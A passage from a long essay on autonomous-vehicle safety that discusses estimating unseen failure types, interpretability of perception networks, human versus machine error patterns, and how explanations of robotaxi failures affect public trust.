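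Suppose a fleet has had 200 failures, which engineers have sorted into 60 classes, and 30 of those classes contain only one failure. By the Good-Turing rule, about 30/200, or 15%, of future failures will be of a kind nobody has seen before. If one of the 200 failures were removed at random, there would be a 15% chance that none of the other 199 belonged to its class. The next failure is in much the same position relative to the 200 already recorded, so its chance of being a new kind is about the same.

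The estimate has a margin of error, which also depends on $N_2$, the number of classes seen exactly twice. A common approximation for the standard error is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{N_1\left(1-\frac{N_1}{N}\right)+2N_2}$$

If 12 classes have occurred twice, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, and the true share is probably between 8% and 22%.

This also limits what fixing known failures can achieve. If the company fixed all 60 classes perfectly and introduced no new faults, its failure rate would fall by about 85%, but the unexplained failures would continue at their old rate.

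The rule assumes that future failures come from the same mixture as past ones, which stops being true when the company changes its software or moves to a new city. It also assumes that failures occur independently and that someone notices them all. If a fault affects 40 cars on the same day, those 40 failures provide little more evidence than one would about how many classes are still unseen.

The result also depends on how engineers sort the failures. If they decide that 15 of the one-off failures belong to classes they already know, the estimate drops from 15% to 7.5% even though the cars haven't changed. A company that wants a low number therefore has a reason to group failures loosely. It should have to define its classes in advance, perhaps by whether a single fix would remove every failure in them. A failure that nobody can explain should count as its own class.

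Uber's record before the Tempe crash shows a more serious weakness, which is that the rule ignores how severe an incident is. The NTSB lists 37 crashes and other incidents involving Uber's test cars in self-driving mode. Other vehicles hit the cars from behind 25 times and sideswiped them eight times, and passing pedestrians vandalised them twice. One car hit a bent post, and one operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and struck a parked car. Sorted this way, the last two incidents were the only ones of their kind, so the rule gives a 5% chance that the next incident would be of a new kind. The Tempe crash was of a new kind and killed someone, and the 5% figure gave no warning that a new kind of incident could be fatal.

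A class of severe failures can be so rare that it hardly affects the estimate. If a class makes up one in 10,000 failures, it has a 2% chance of appearing among the first 200, and missing it adds only 0.01 percentage points to the true share of unseen failures. But if each of its failures does 10,000 times as much harm as a typical one, as a death might compared with a dented bumper, the class causes about half of all the harm.

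There are too few serious crashes for the rule to be useful when applied to them alone. If a fleet has had three serious crashes, each of a different kind, the rule gives 100%. Near misses and simulated crashes would provide more cases, but the estimate would then describe those events, and serious crashes on the road may have a different mixture of causes.

### Many rare hazards

In 2018, Koopman argued that finding and fixing failures one at a time may stop making cars much safer long before they are safe enough. This approach works well if a few common hazards cause most failures. But if the failures come from a huge number of extremely rare hazards, fixing one makes almost no difference, and the next failure is likely to have a different cause.

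Suppose two fleets each fail once per million miles. The first fleet's failures come from 50 equally common hazards, and the second's come from 100,000. Both fleets' operators fix each hazard the first time it causes a failure. The first fleet halves its failure rate after about 35 million miles. The second needs about 69 billion miles, which would take roughly 350 years at 200 million miles a year.

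The two fleets start with the same failure rate, but the Good-Turing rule gives different results for them. If both companies recorded 200 failures without fixing anything, the first fleet would average about four classes of failure that had occurred only once, so the rule would give about 2%. In the second fleet, nearly every failure would be the only one of its kind, so the rule would give close to 100%. A regulator could therefore use the rule to check whether Koopman's worry applies to a particular fleet, at least for failures common enough to count, though the worry would remain for rare and severe ones.

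A fleet like the second one needs fixes that each work for many hazards. Uber's decision to keep an object's tracking history is an example, because it helps with anything that moves into the car's path while its classification is uncertain, including things nobody has thought of. The simple braking program described earlier has the same advantage. Neither would help if the sensors didn't detect the object.

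### Looking inside the network

The methods described so far test a network from outside, by changing its input and observing its output. Researchers also try to explain what happens inside. Some draw heat maps showing which parts of an image most influenced the result, while others look for groups of artificial neurons that respond to something recognisable, such as a wheel.

Heat maps of which parts of an image a classifier relies on can reveal problems that ordinary tests miss. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues used them to examine a classifier that was good at recognising horses, and found that it was partly relying on a photographer's tag in the corner of many of the horse pictures. The test pictures had the same tag, so the classifier scored well on them too. When the researchers added the tag to a picture of a car, the classifier labelled it a horse. This classifier was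 of an older type than a neural network, but a network can learn the same kind of shortcut.

Explanations of this kind can also mislead. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular methods produced much the same heat maps after the researchers replaced what a network had learned with random numbers. Those maps mostly showed the outlines of objects in the image. Explanations may also stop applying when developers retrain a network. Salvi and colleagues note that monitors built on particular neurons don't allow for such changes and need access to the network's internals.

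Even in the horse example, the heat maps only suggested the shortcut, and it took a test with the tag added to confirm it. Similarly, if an internal analysis suggested that a driving system's network recognises pedestrians mainly by their legs, engineers would still have to test it on people in long coats. The analysis would be useful only if nobody would otherwise have thought of that test.

Researchers could measure how often that happens. They could give the same perception network to two teams, one with full access to its internals and one that could only test it from outside. Each team would have the same time and budget to predict 20 conditions, not found in the test data, in which the network fails. A third team would photograph those conditions on real roads and count how many predictions were right. If the team with access did clearly better, regulators would have good reason to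 ask for internal explanations as well as test results. If it did no better, they could reasonably ask developers to spend the money on testing more conditions instead.

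## Whether human error is better understood

Researchers know a great deal about which drivers crash and when, but they often can't tell why a particular driver failed to see a cyclist. People who want explanations from machines often assume that we understand human drivers' failures better than this.

### The 94% figure

The best-known evidence is NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), which covers 5,471 crashes between July 2005 and December 2007. Researchers monitored police and ambulance radio to reach crashes before anyone cleared the scene, then interviewed drivers and witnesses. They included only crashes that happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, brought an ambulance, and left at least one car or other light vehicle needing a tow. After weighting, the sample represents about 2.2 million crashes.

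For each crash, the researchers normally chose one "critical reason". This is the immediate reason for the event that made the crash unavoidable, and is often the last failure in a chain. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) reports that they assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the road or weather in 2%. In the other 2%, they couldn't determine it. The driver errors divide as follows:

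| Type of error | Share of driver errors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 41% | distraction, failing to look properly |
| Decision | 33% | driving too fast for the conditions, misjudging a gap |
| Performance | 11% | overcorrecting, poor steering |
| Non-performance | 7% | falling asleep, having a heart attack |
| Other | 8% | |

NHTSA warns against quoting the 94% as the share of crashes that drivers cause, as people often do, because a critical reason is neither the cause of a crash nor a finding of fault. In one crash in the survey, a pickup driver tried to pass a minivan in heavy rain, lost control and hit a concrete barrier. The researchers noted that the pickup's rear tyres had less than a millimetre of tread, but gave the critical reason as driving too fast for the conditions. The crash therefore counts towards the 94%, although better tyres might have prevented it. The researchers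 also inspected only the outside of each vehicle, so they would have missed most internal faults.

The survey's published categories also give little idea of why the driver went wrong in as many as 39% of the driver errors. The largest category, at 20%, is "inadequate surveillance", which means that the driver either didn't look or looked and didn't see. About another 19% fall into categories labelled "other/unknown", which include some errors that were uncommon but well understood.

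### Patterns across many drivers

Crashes by human drivers are much easier to understand in large numbers. *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, 2024) cites official figures that link 28% of American road deaths to alcohol, 26% to speed, 9% to distraction and 2% to drowsiness. It also notes that a 60-year-old driver is about 3.5 times safer than a 16-year-old. In the crash survey, 23% of tired drivers made a performance error, compared with 11% of drivers who weren't tired, but the researchers couldn't determine whether fatigue was present in 28% of drivers.

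Some of these patterns last for decades. Drunk driving has accounted for roughly 30% of American road deaths since the mid-1990s. Police can therefore plan where and when to stop drivers, and insurers can set a premium for a teenager who has never crashed.

These patterns describe the conditions in which people crash. An operator could look for similar patterns in its fleet's failures, but it would have far less data. American drivers together cover 271 million miles, Waymo's entire driverless total, in about 45 minutes. A fleet's patterns may also change with the next software update, whereas alcohol will affect next year's drivers much as it affected last year's. Human failures are therefore easier to predict in total, although the patterns don't explain individual failures.

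### When a driver looks and doesn't see

In 2002, Martin Langham and colleagues studied crashes in which drivers hit parked police cars and said they hadn't seen them. Police cars have bright markings and flashing lights, so poor visibility was an unlikely explanation. In laboratory tests, experienced drivers took longer to respond to a police car parked in line with the traffic than to one parked at an angle. Langham and colleagues suggested that some drivers weren't paying enough attention, while others saw a police car pointing along the road and assumed it was moving. They recommended parking police cars at an angle.

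Langham and colleagues identified a condition under which crashes occurred, two plausible mechanisms and a fix that might work for both, but they couldn't tell which mechanism caused a particular crash. Engineers often understand a failure of learned perception about as well.

Forgetting is another possible mechanism. In 2019, Chloe Robbins and colleagues at the University of Nottingham tested drivers at junctions in a simulator. The drivers failed to report an approaching motorcycle between 13% and 18% of the time, in some cases after looking straight at it. A driver who says "I looked and the road was clear" may therefore have overlooked the motorcycle or seen it and forgotten it a second later, and she probably can't tell which.

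People are also poor at explaining their own choices. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They picked the pair on the far right about four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues in Sweden asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked for their reasons. Most people didn't notice the swap and explained why they had preferred a face they had just rejected.

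Drivers have another reason to give a wrong account, since they can lose money or their licence over a crash. NHTSA wanted its researchers to reach the scene quickly, partly because drivers tend to rethink what happened after they leave and may change their story.

An automated car leaves a record that investigators cannot get from a human driver, such as the moment-by-moment list of classifications from the Uber crash in Tempe.

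### Asking more of machines than of people

In 2019, the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued that people expect too much transparency from algorithms because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. As London did for medicine, they pointed out that people act for reasons they can't accurately report. They thought a machine's decisions should be explained the way we accept from a person, in terms of beliefs and goals rather than internal workings. For example, if a judge refuses bail because she believes the defendant will flee, we accept that explanation without knowing what her neurons were doing.

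Their argument works better for decisions than for perception. When a car slows down because its software predicts that a child will follow a ball into the road, the prediction is something like a reason. But neither a driver nor a network has a reason for failing to notice a cyclist. The driver's "I didn't see her" is about as informative as a log showing that the detector drew no box. The log would be enough of an explanation if we asked no more of the car than we do of the driver.

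Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that some situations do justify asking more of algorithms than of people, and they applied this argument to automated transport. Two differences between robotaxis and human drivers support it. The first is that one fix can reach a whole fleet, whereas explaining one driver's lapse helps with only that driver. This justifies asking for the conditions in which a failure occurs and for evidence that the fix works, but not for a full account of the network's internals. The two sides are therefore closer on driving than they first appear.

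Second, people can use their own eyesight to guess what another person will miss. A cyclist wears a bright jacket at dusk because she knows how hard it is to see a dark one. If networks miss different things, her guess about what an automated car will detect may be wrong.

### Whether networks make people's mistakes

Researchers can test this by showing people and networks the same images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured what they call error consistency, which is how far two observers make errors on the same images. Two good observers will agree on most images simply because both are usually right, so the measure has to subtract that agreement. If the observers are right with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share of images equal to

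$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency compares this with the agreement that the researchers observe:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A value of 0 means the two observers agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

In the main test, ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car or dog. The 1,280 images combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The table gives the results, and its last column converts each value of $\kappa$ into a figure that is easier to picture, for two observers who each get 10% of images wrong.

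| Pair | $\kappa$ | If one is wrong, chance that the other is too |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated observers | 0 | 10% |
| A person and ResNet-50, a standard network | 0.07 | 16% |
| Two people | 0.33 | 40% |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain | 0.71 | 74% |

The two networks shared far more errors with each other than either did with people, so a second network can't be relied on to catch the first one's mistakes. Two people also shared fewer errors than one might expect. When one person gets an image wrong, another will usually get it right, so what we see ourselves is only a rough guide to what someone else will miss.

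These images exaggerate the difference between people and networks because the researchers counted the object's shape as the right answer, and networks of that period relied heavily on texture. The gap was smaller for plain black silhouettes.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recalculated earlier results for 52 networks with margins of error. The margins were too wide to rank the networks reliably, but people still agreed with one another more than the networks agreed with them. *LAION-C* (2025) reports error consistency values between 0.15 and 0.45 for newer models and a different set of distorted images.

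In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred images before showing them to a network. Its consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, which closed about half of the remaining gap. They attribute this to blurring removing fine detail that people can't take in at a short glance. Part of the difference between the network and people may therefore come from how briefly people saw the images, and drivers usually get a longer look.

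The latest results, from August 2026, show that some models are now more accurate than people on one task and still make human-like mistakes. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared 45 models with ten people on 80 silhouettes. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people. Four of these shared people's errors about as much as people shared one another's, and the other 30 fell short, typically reaching 78% of that level. The test was small, and silhouettes had been the easier case in 2020 too. These are also general image models, whereas a robotaxi may combine cameras with lidar and radar.

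Machine errors can be predictable even when they differ from human ones. An engineer who knows that a network relies on texture can predict that it will struggle with an unusually painted van. Machine errors also tend to repeat. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), models had to click on items on a computer screen, and when researchers gave a model the same task again, it repeated 64% to 83% of its errors. Engineers can therefore reproduce and study many machine errors, but they can't rerun the moment when a driver failed to see a motorcycle at a junction.

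This repetition also makes a model bad at checking itself. A second attempt by GPT-6.1 exposed only 4 of its 23 errors, while a different model exposed 14. This result is more encouraging about using a second network than the 2020 results were, although the task was very different from driving.

### Which crashes driverless cars have

Crash records suggest that the differences extend to the road. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a November 2026 preprint by Doyeon Jang, compares driverless crashes from several companies with a national sample of police-reported human crashes from 2021 to 2024. Crashes in which a vehicle turned across another's path made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human crashes, at 23% to 46% of the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 19% to 56%. The ranges depend mainly on which minor crashes Jang left out. In rear-end crashes, driverless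 cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front.

Jang, the preprint's only author, used a language model to classify each crash by type from the company's description. Its classifications matched the companies' answers on the federal form 74% of the time. The result for single-vehicle crashes is fairly secure, because the model found all 59 that Jang could check and wrongly labeled some other crashes as single-vehicle, which would make the difference look smaller than it is. The form doesn't identify turns across another vehicle's path, so Jang couldn't check those directly. An indirect check using recorded turns supported the finding in most comparisons, but not after Jang adjusted the human crashes to match the conditions in which driverless cars operate.

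The model's output also tended to follow the companies' accounts. In 26 crashes, the points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model's output matched this in only seven. Jang therefore used the points of contact for the rear-end result. Excluding Waymo, which accounted for 79% of the driverless crashes, changed that result little but left too few crashes for a precise figure.

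If the findings hold, driverless cars have fewer of the crashes we associate with human error, such as colliding after misjudging a gap or running off the road after drinking. But we can learn little from the mix of crashes about how predictable the cars' own failures are.

In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, IIHS researchers Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) used the federal crash survey to estimate how many crashes automation could prevent by removing certain human errors. They found that 23% of crashes involved only errors of sensing or perceiving, and another 10% involved a driver who was drunk, asleep or otherwise incapacitated. If automated cars avoided these crashes but otherwise drove like people, they would prevent about a third of all crashes. Many of the rest involved poor decisions such as speeding, mistakes in controlling the car,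 or wrong predictions about other road users.

The 23% is much lower than the 41% of driver errors that NHTSA classed as recognition errors. NHTSA's researchers normally chose one reason per crash, while Mueller and colleagues counted every contributing factor and included a crash in the 23% only if perception was the sole problem. A crash in which a speeding driver fails to notice a red light could therefore count toward the 41% but not the 23%. How well we seem to understand human error depends partly on how researchers classify crashes.

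Automated cars could prevent more than the estimated third of crashes, since developers can program them not to speed. Waymo's 68% lower crash rate in the later IIHS study suggests that its cars avoid many other human errors, though the two figures cover different crashes. But the 2020 estimate was generous in assuming that every car on the road would be automated, with sensors that worked perfectly and systems that never malfunctioned (IIHS, *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes*, 2020). If networks caused one new perception crash for every three human perception crashes they prevented, the benefit would fall from 33% to about 25%.

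### Testing which failures are easier to predict

Researchers could compare human and software failures by asking people to forecast them. They would collect several thousand recorded road scenes, run the sensor data through the driving software, and show the same scenes to drivers in a simulator. Before seeing any results, forecasters would mark the 10% of scenes in which they expected the most failures, once for the drivers and once for the software.

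If the forecasters guessed at random, the scenes they marked would contain about 10% of the failures. Suppose the scenes they actually marked contained 60% of the drivers' failures but only 25% of the software's. With 100 failures of each kind, chance could shift either figure by roughly ten percentage points, so the 35-point gap would be clear evidence that the software's failures were harder to predict. Similar figures for both would undermine the claim that human error is easier to predict.

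Both ordinary road users and the software's engineers should forecast failures, because they use forecasts differently. A pedestrian has to judge whether an approaching car will notice her, while engineers decide where and in what weather the car may drive. If only the engineers could predict the software's failures, the operator could still keep its cars out of the worst conditions, but pedestrians would be safer not assuming that a car will notice what a human driver would.

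Drivers may pay more attention in a simulator than on the road, so researchers should check the human results against recordings from taxis with cameras. They should also repeat the test in a new city and after each major software update. If forecasts about people stayed accurate but forecasts about the software were wrong after every update, regulators would have good reason to require new evidence about the software's failures each time, even though they don't retest licensed drivers every few months.

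## What explaining a failure does to trust

Operators explain their cars' failures partly to win back trust. An explanation may reassure people even if it is wrong, so a car can become more popular without becoming safer. Anyone who wants failures explained before deployment therefore has to ask what people learn about the car from an explanation, as well as how it makes them feel.

### Trust and justified reliance

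Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on something when the outcome matters. Reliance is the act of depending on it, such as getting into a robotaxi. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, write that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. Someone who distrusts robotaxis may still take one because it is raining and there is no bus.

Relying on a car is justified if it is good enough for the journey. A passenger who dozes off in a car with a dreadful safety record trusts it too much. Someone can also trust a car too little, for example by refusing it and taking a much more dangerous taxi. A good explanation of a dangerous fault should lower a passenger's trust. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, uses "assurance" for anything about a machine that affects a user's trust, and points out that an assurance can lower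 trust as well as raise it.

Trust also affects different decisions for passengers, the public and regulators. A passenger decides whether to ride. A cyclist has to share the road with the car whether or not she trusts it, so her distrust affects how she cycles and votes. A regulator decides for both of them and can demand data that neither will see. Nearly all the experiments put people in the position of a passenger or of someone taking advice from a computer.

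### Learning why a machine errs

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports three classic studies in which students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army base, and said whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave its answer. The students initially assumed the aid was trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless someone had told them why it might err. Students who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

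Extra reliance can help or hurt, depending on the aid. If a student is right on a share $h$ of the slides, the aid is right on a share $a$, and their errors are unrelated, then when the two disagree the aid is right with probability

$$\frac{a(1-h)}{a(1-h)+h(1-a)}$$

Suppose the student is right 80% of the time. An aid that is right 90% of the time will be right in 69% of their disagreements, so she should usually defer to it. An aid that is right 60% of the time will be right in only 27% of them. Someone could truthfully tell her that either aid sometimes mistakes shadows for people. If that explanation makes her defer more often, she will find more soldiers with the first aid and fewer with the second.

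The same explanation could help the student if she used it differently. Suppose the 60% aid makes all its mistakes on slides with heavy shadow, which are half the total. A student who knew this could follow the aid on the remaining slides, where it is always right, and ignore it on the heavily shadowed ones. She would have good reason to rely on a poor aid, because she would know from the explanation where it fails.

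Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied what happens when people see errors and get no explanation. In five studies totaling 2,367 participants, people predicted either how well business students would do or how American states ranked for airline passengers. They then chose whether a statistical model or a person (usually themselves) would make the forecasts that determined their bonus. The model was more accurate in every study, with people's errors 15% to 29% larger than the model's for the students and nearly twice as large for the airline rankings.

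Before choosing, each participant saw how the model had performed, how the person had performed, both, or neither. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. This held even among people who had seen the model outperform the person, although in one of the smaller studies the result for that group could have been due to chance. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen neither perform and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model. Confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 among people who had seen neither and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own, a difference that could have been due to chance.

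People abandoned the better forecaster even though they had seen the comparison. Publishing Waymo's crash rate beside the human rate may therefore not be enough to keep people's trust in robotaxis after a crash.

People often trust machines at first, though. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in six experiments that ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This is consistent with the other two sets of results, in which trust fell once the errors became visible. Dzindolet's students trusted the aid at the start, and the participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' first study who had seen no forecasts had more confidence in the model than in themselves.

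It is sometimes reasonable to lose more trust in a machine than in a person after a single error, because every car with the same software may share a robotaxi's fault, while a driver's lapse is mostly evidence about that driver. This doesn't excuse the people who bet against the better forecaster, since they had seen 10 or 15 of its forecasts and could judge its overall accuracy. But someone who has seen one video of a robotaxi driving past a school bus has much less evidence, and can reasonably guess that it will happen again until somebody shows otherwise.

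Like an explanation, some control over a system can bring people back to it after a failure. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A robotaxi company might get a similar effect by letting passengers ask for a gentler ride. That could be pleasant, but it wouldn't show them whether the car detects cyclists.

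### Explanations during the ride

Simulator experiments can separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the driving more cleanly than real crashes can. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) put 39 people in a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset. Each person took three rides of about four minutes in a self-driving car that announced what it was doing and why. The car obeyed the rules and hit nothing on every ride.

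On one ride the announcements were vague. Every traffic light was a "traffic sign", every pedestrian a "road user", and anything else that moved a "vehicle", so passengers couldn't tell if the perception system had mislabelled something. On the other two rides the announcements were specific and revealed the mistakes. In one, a single announcement out of 22 was wrong, calling a car a van. In the other, 12 out of 24 were wrong, and the car might announce a cyclist when the passenger could see a pedestrian. Passengers then rated their feelings from 1 to 7:

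| Announcements | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Wanted to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, about 5% wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, 50% wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

Passengers were clearly more anxious when half the announcements were wrong than on either of the other rides, and they felt less safe than when only one was wrong. Vague announcements made them feel about as safe as specific, mostly correct ones. The results therefore don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that vague explanations which hid errors led to lower feelings of safety. The difference between 4.89 and 4.93 is negligible, and the comparison with the ride where half were wrong was not statistically significant. Each kind of announcement also had its own route through the simulated town, so the roads may account for some of the differences.

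Unfortunately, the table could give a company that wants calm passengers a reason to keep its explanations vague. Being specific gains the company almost nothing if its perception system is good, and vagueness hides the problem if the system is poor. Omeiza and colleagues also cite earlier research in which placebo explanations, which sound like reasons but contain no information, had positive effects on people similar to those of real explanations.

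A larger experiment tested false explanations. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people short videos of a simulated self-driving car dealing with situations such as a pedestrian jumping into the road or an object falling off the vehicle ahead. Each person watched nine situations three times, with identical driving but a different explanation each time. In one version the car correctly explained what it was doing and why, in another it got the reason wrong, and in the third it got both wrong.

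Errors in the car's explanations reduced people's comfort in relying on the car, their willingness to leave it in control and their satisfaction with the explanations. They also reduced confidence in the car's driving, even though the driving had not changed. The drops were larger when the errors were more serious and when the situation looked more dangerous.

*Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reports whether people would rather rely on the car or take control themselves. Each answer was a choice between the two, which the researchers rescaled to run from 1 to 10. The average was 3.65 with accurate explanations, 2.43 when the reason was wrong and 1.60 when everything was wrong. If 1 means that nobody would rely on the car and 10 that everybody would, the shares preferring to rely on it are about 29%, 16% and 7%. So people wanted to take over most of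 the time, even with perfect driving and accurate explanations.

These effects are probably larger than they would be in a real taxi. Participants saw the same drive with different explanations, which made the errors easy to notice, and they watched videos instead of riding in a car. Their average age was under 24, and many were students taking part for course credit.

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that a wrong explanation lowered ratings of the driving, but the lower ratings may be justified. If the car announces a cyclist where there is a pedestrian, its perception may be wrong too, and that could affect how it drives next time. This inference holds only if the announcement comes from the same perception system that guides the car. A separate program could give wrong explanations for a car that drives well, or fluent and plausible ones for a car that drives badly, and passengers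 can't tell which source an explanation comes from.

People can catch a false explanation when they can see the road for themselves. Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study in which non-experts tended to miss wrong explanations and believe the system anyway. After a crash, the public is in the same position as those non-experts. If a company reports that its software misjudged the angle of a towed pickup, people watching the news can't check whether that explanation is true.

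Asking people whether an explanation makes them feel better is a weak test of trust. *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020) asked people where they would sit in an ordinary car, a self-driving car and a self-driving car that explained itself. Of those who would change seats once the car gave explanations, 83.3% gave feeling relieved and relaxed as the reason. The study concluded that explanations are associated with higher trust. That is plausible, but the percentage excludes everyone who would keep the same seat, and the cars were imaginary.

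### Repairing trust after a failure

Most research on regaining trust after a failure comes from laboratory studies of robots. In 2023, Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan had people work with a robot that kept making mistakes. After each mistake, the robot apologised, denied responsibility, explained what had happened or promised to do better. None of these responses fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy after repeated mistakes. Explanations worked about as well as apologies and promises, while denials did worst. If an explanation does no more than an apology, people are probably responding more to the gesture than to the information.

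Information matters more when people can act on it. In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023), 55 people helped a robot put household objects on a shelf. When the robot failed, it gave one of three levels of explanation. The shortest was "I can't pick up the object". The next added the cause, such as the object being too big for its gripper, and the fullest also mentioned the last step that had worked. Whether people solved the problem depended on both the type of failure and the level of explanation. Their satisfaction depended partly on what the robot had told them in earlier rounds.

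A robotaxi passenger usually has nothing to fix, so the same sort of explanation is less useful to her. Khanna and colleagues describe another experiment in which a robot's justification for a failure reduced the damage to trust only when the consequences were less serious. Passengers may forgive a company that explains a missed pick-up, but that gives little reason to expect the same after an injury.

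### How safe people say they want the cars to be

People want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers even when there is no failure to explain. The demand mentioned earlier, for cars four to five times as safe, comes from a survey of 499 residents of Tianjin, China. For *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu showed half the respondents a series of death rates for human-driven cars and the other half a series for self-driving cars, and asked how acceptable each rate was. Comparing the two groups' answers is better than asking people directly for a multiple, because nobody has to invent a number.

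In absolute terms, half the respondents said they would accept self-driving cars only at a death rate about 350 times lower than the current global one, or roughly one death a year for every two million people. If they were four to five times more tolerant of human drivers, they would accept human driving only if it became 70 to 90 times safer than it is now. Yet people in Tianjin travel in human-driven cars every day. Surveys like this are a better guide to how people compare the two kinds of car than to the risks they will take.

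Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, looked for the reasons behind such demands. In the first of their three studies, they asked 1,745 Americans what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%. The researchers also asked half the participants how safe a self-driving taxi would have to be before they would ride in it, and asked the other half the same question about a human Uber or Lyft driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver, the level RAND's permissive policy would have allowed.

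People who thought more highly of their own driving demanded a safer car. Among respondents asked about a self-driving car, those who rated themselves at least 10% better than average had about one-tenth the odds of accepting a car that was 10% safer, compared with those who rated themselves lower. This estimate is rough because only 7% of respondents were in the lower group. The MIT Press Reader's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, written by one of the researchers, explains that a car slightly better than average appeals only to the few drivers who think they are average or worse.

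Shariff and colleagues treat the 66% as plain overconfidence, but some of it could be true. Suppose a tenth of drivers crash ten times as often as everybody else. If the others have one crash each over some period, the average is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.9$$

Nine in ten drivers would then be right to say that accidents would fall by 47% if everyone drove like them. For those drivers, a car only 10% safer than average would be less safe than driving themselves. The second study avoids this problem by asking people what percentage of other drivers they are safer than. Only half of drivers can be safer than the median driver, however uneven the crash rates are, and respondents still rated themselves far too highly.

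People were somewhat stricter with the self-driving taxi than with an equally safe human driver, so their inflated view of their own driving doesn't fully explain why they ask more of the car. In the first study, this difference was clear only at the highest safety levels. The third study tried to correct that inflated view to see whether people would then ask less of the car, and the researchers concluded that such biases are very hard to overcome.

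If Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is right and deaths have fallen as much, its cars already meet the Tianjin standard. Yet the motoring organisation AAA found in early 2025 that only 13% of American drivers would trust a self-driving car enough to ride in one, and about six in ten were afraid to. Most of the drivers surveyed had probably never been in one, so few could have been reacting to how it drove.

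People's high safety demands don't show what level regulators should set, because someone who wrongly believes he is safer than two thirds of drivers will reject a car that would protect him. But these demands limit how many people will ride in self-driving cars, and RAND's estimate of lives saved depended on people accepting the cars.

### An explanation as a prediction

A company writes its explanation after it knows what happened, so the explanation will fit the failure whether it is true or false. Fitting the recording is therefore weak evidence that it is true. Predicting a failure nobody has yet seen is much better evidence. If $E$ is the claim that the explanation is right and $D$ is the result of a new trial, then

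$$\frac{P(E\mid D)}{P(\text{not }E\mid D)}=\frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not }E)}\times\frac{P(D\mid E)}{P(D\mid \text{not }E)}$$

Suppose a regulator gives a company's explanation of a failure a 20% chance of being right, or odds of one to four. If the explanation is right, the old software should fail in 80% of trials under some condition that nobody has tested. If it is wrong, the software should fail in about 10% of them. One failure multiplies the odds by eight and raises the regulator's confidence to 67%. A second raises it to 94%. If the car instead passes the first trial, confidence drops to about 5%. The trials have to differ, because a second run of the same scene adds little.

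The explanation also has to be specific enough for a test to prove it wrong. An announcement that the car stopped "because of the traffic sign" is not, since it is compatible with almost anything the perception system might have detected. A regulator could ask the company to write two lists before testing, one of scenes where the faulty software will fail and one of similar-looking scenes where it won't. Waymo's account of its school bus problem would have supported a reasonably good first list, because it identified the software release and the situation. The January 2026 violation, which followed a wrong answer from a remote agent, would have been on neither list.

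The regulator could also test whether the explanation adds anything to the raw recordings. It could give the recordings of a failure to two groups of outside engineers, give the company's explanation to only one group, and ask both to predict which of 100 new scenes will make the software fail. If the group with the explanation gets 80 right and the other gets 60, the explanation has helped them predict failures. If both get 60, it has made the failure sound understood without improving their predictions. Simulation and track tests with dummies could supply the scenes without endangering anyone, within the limits of those methods.

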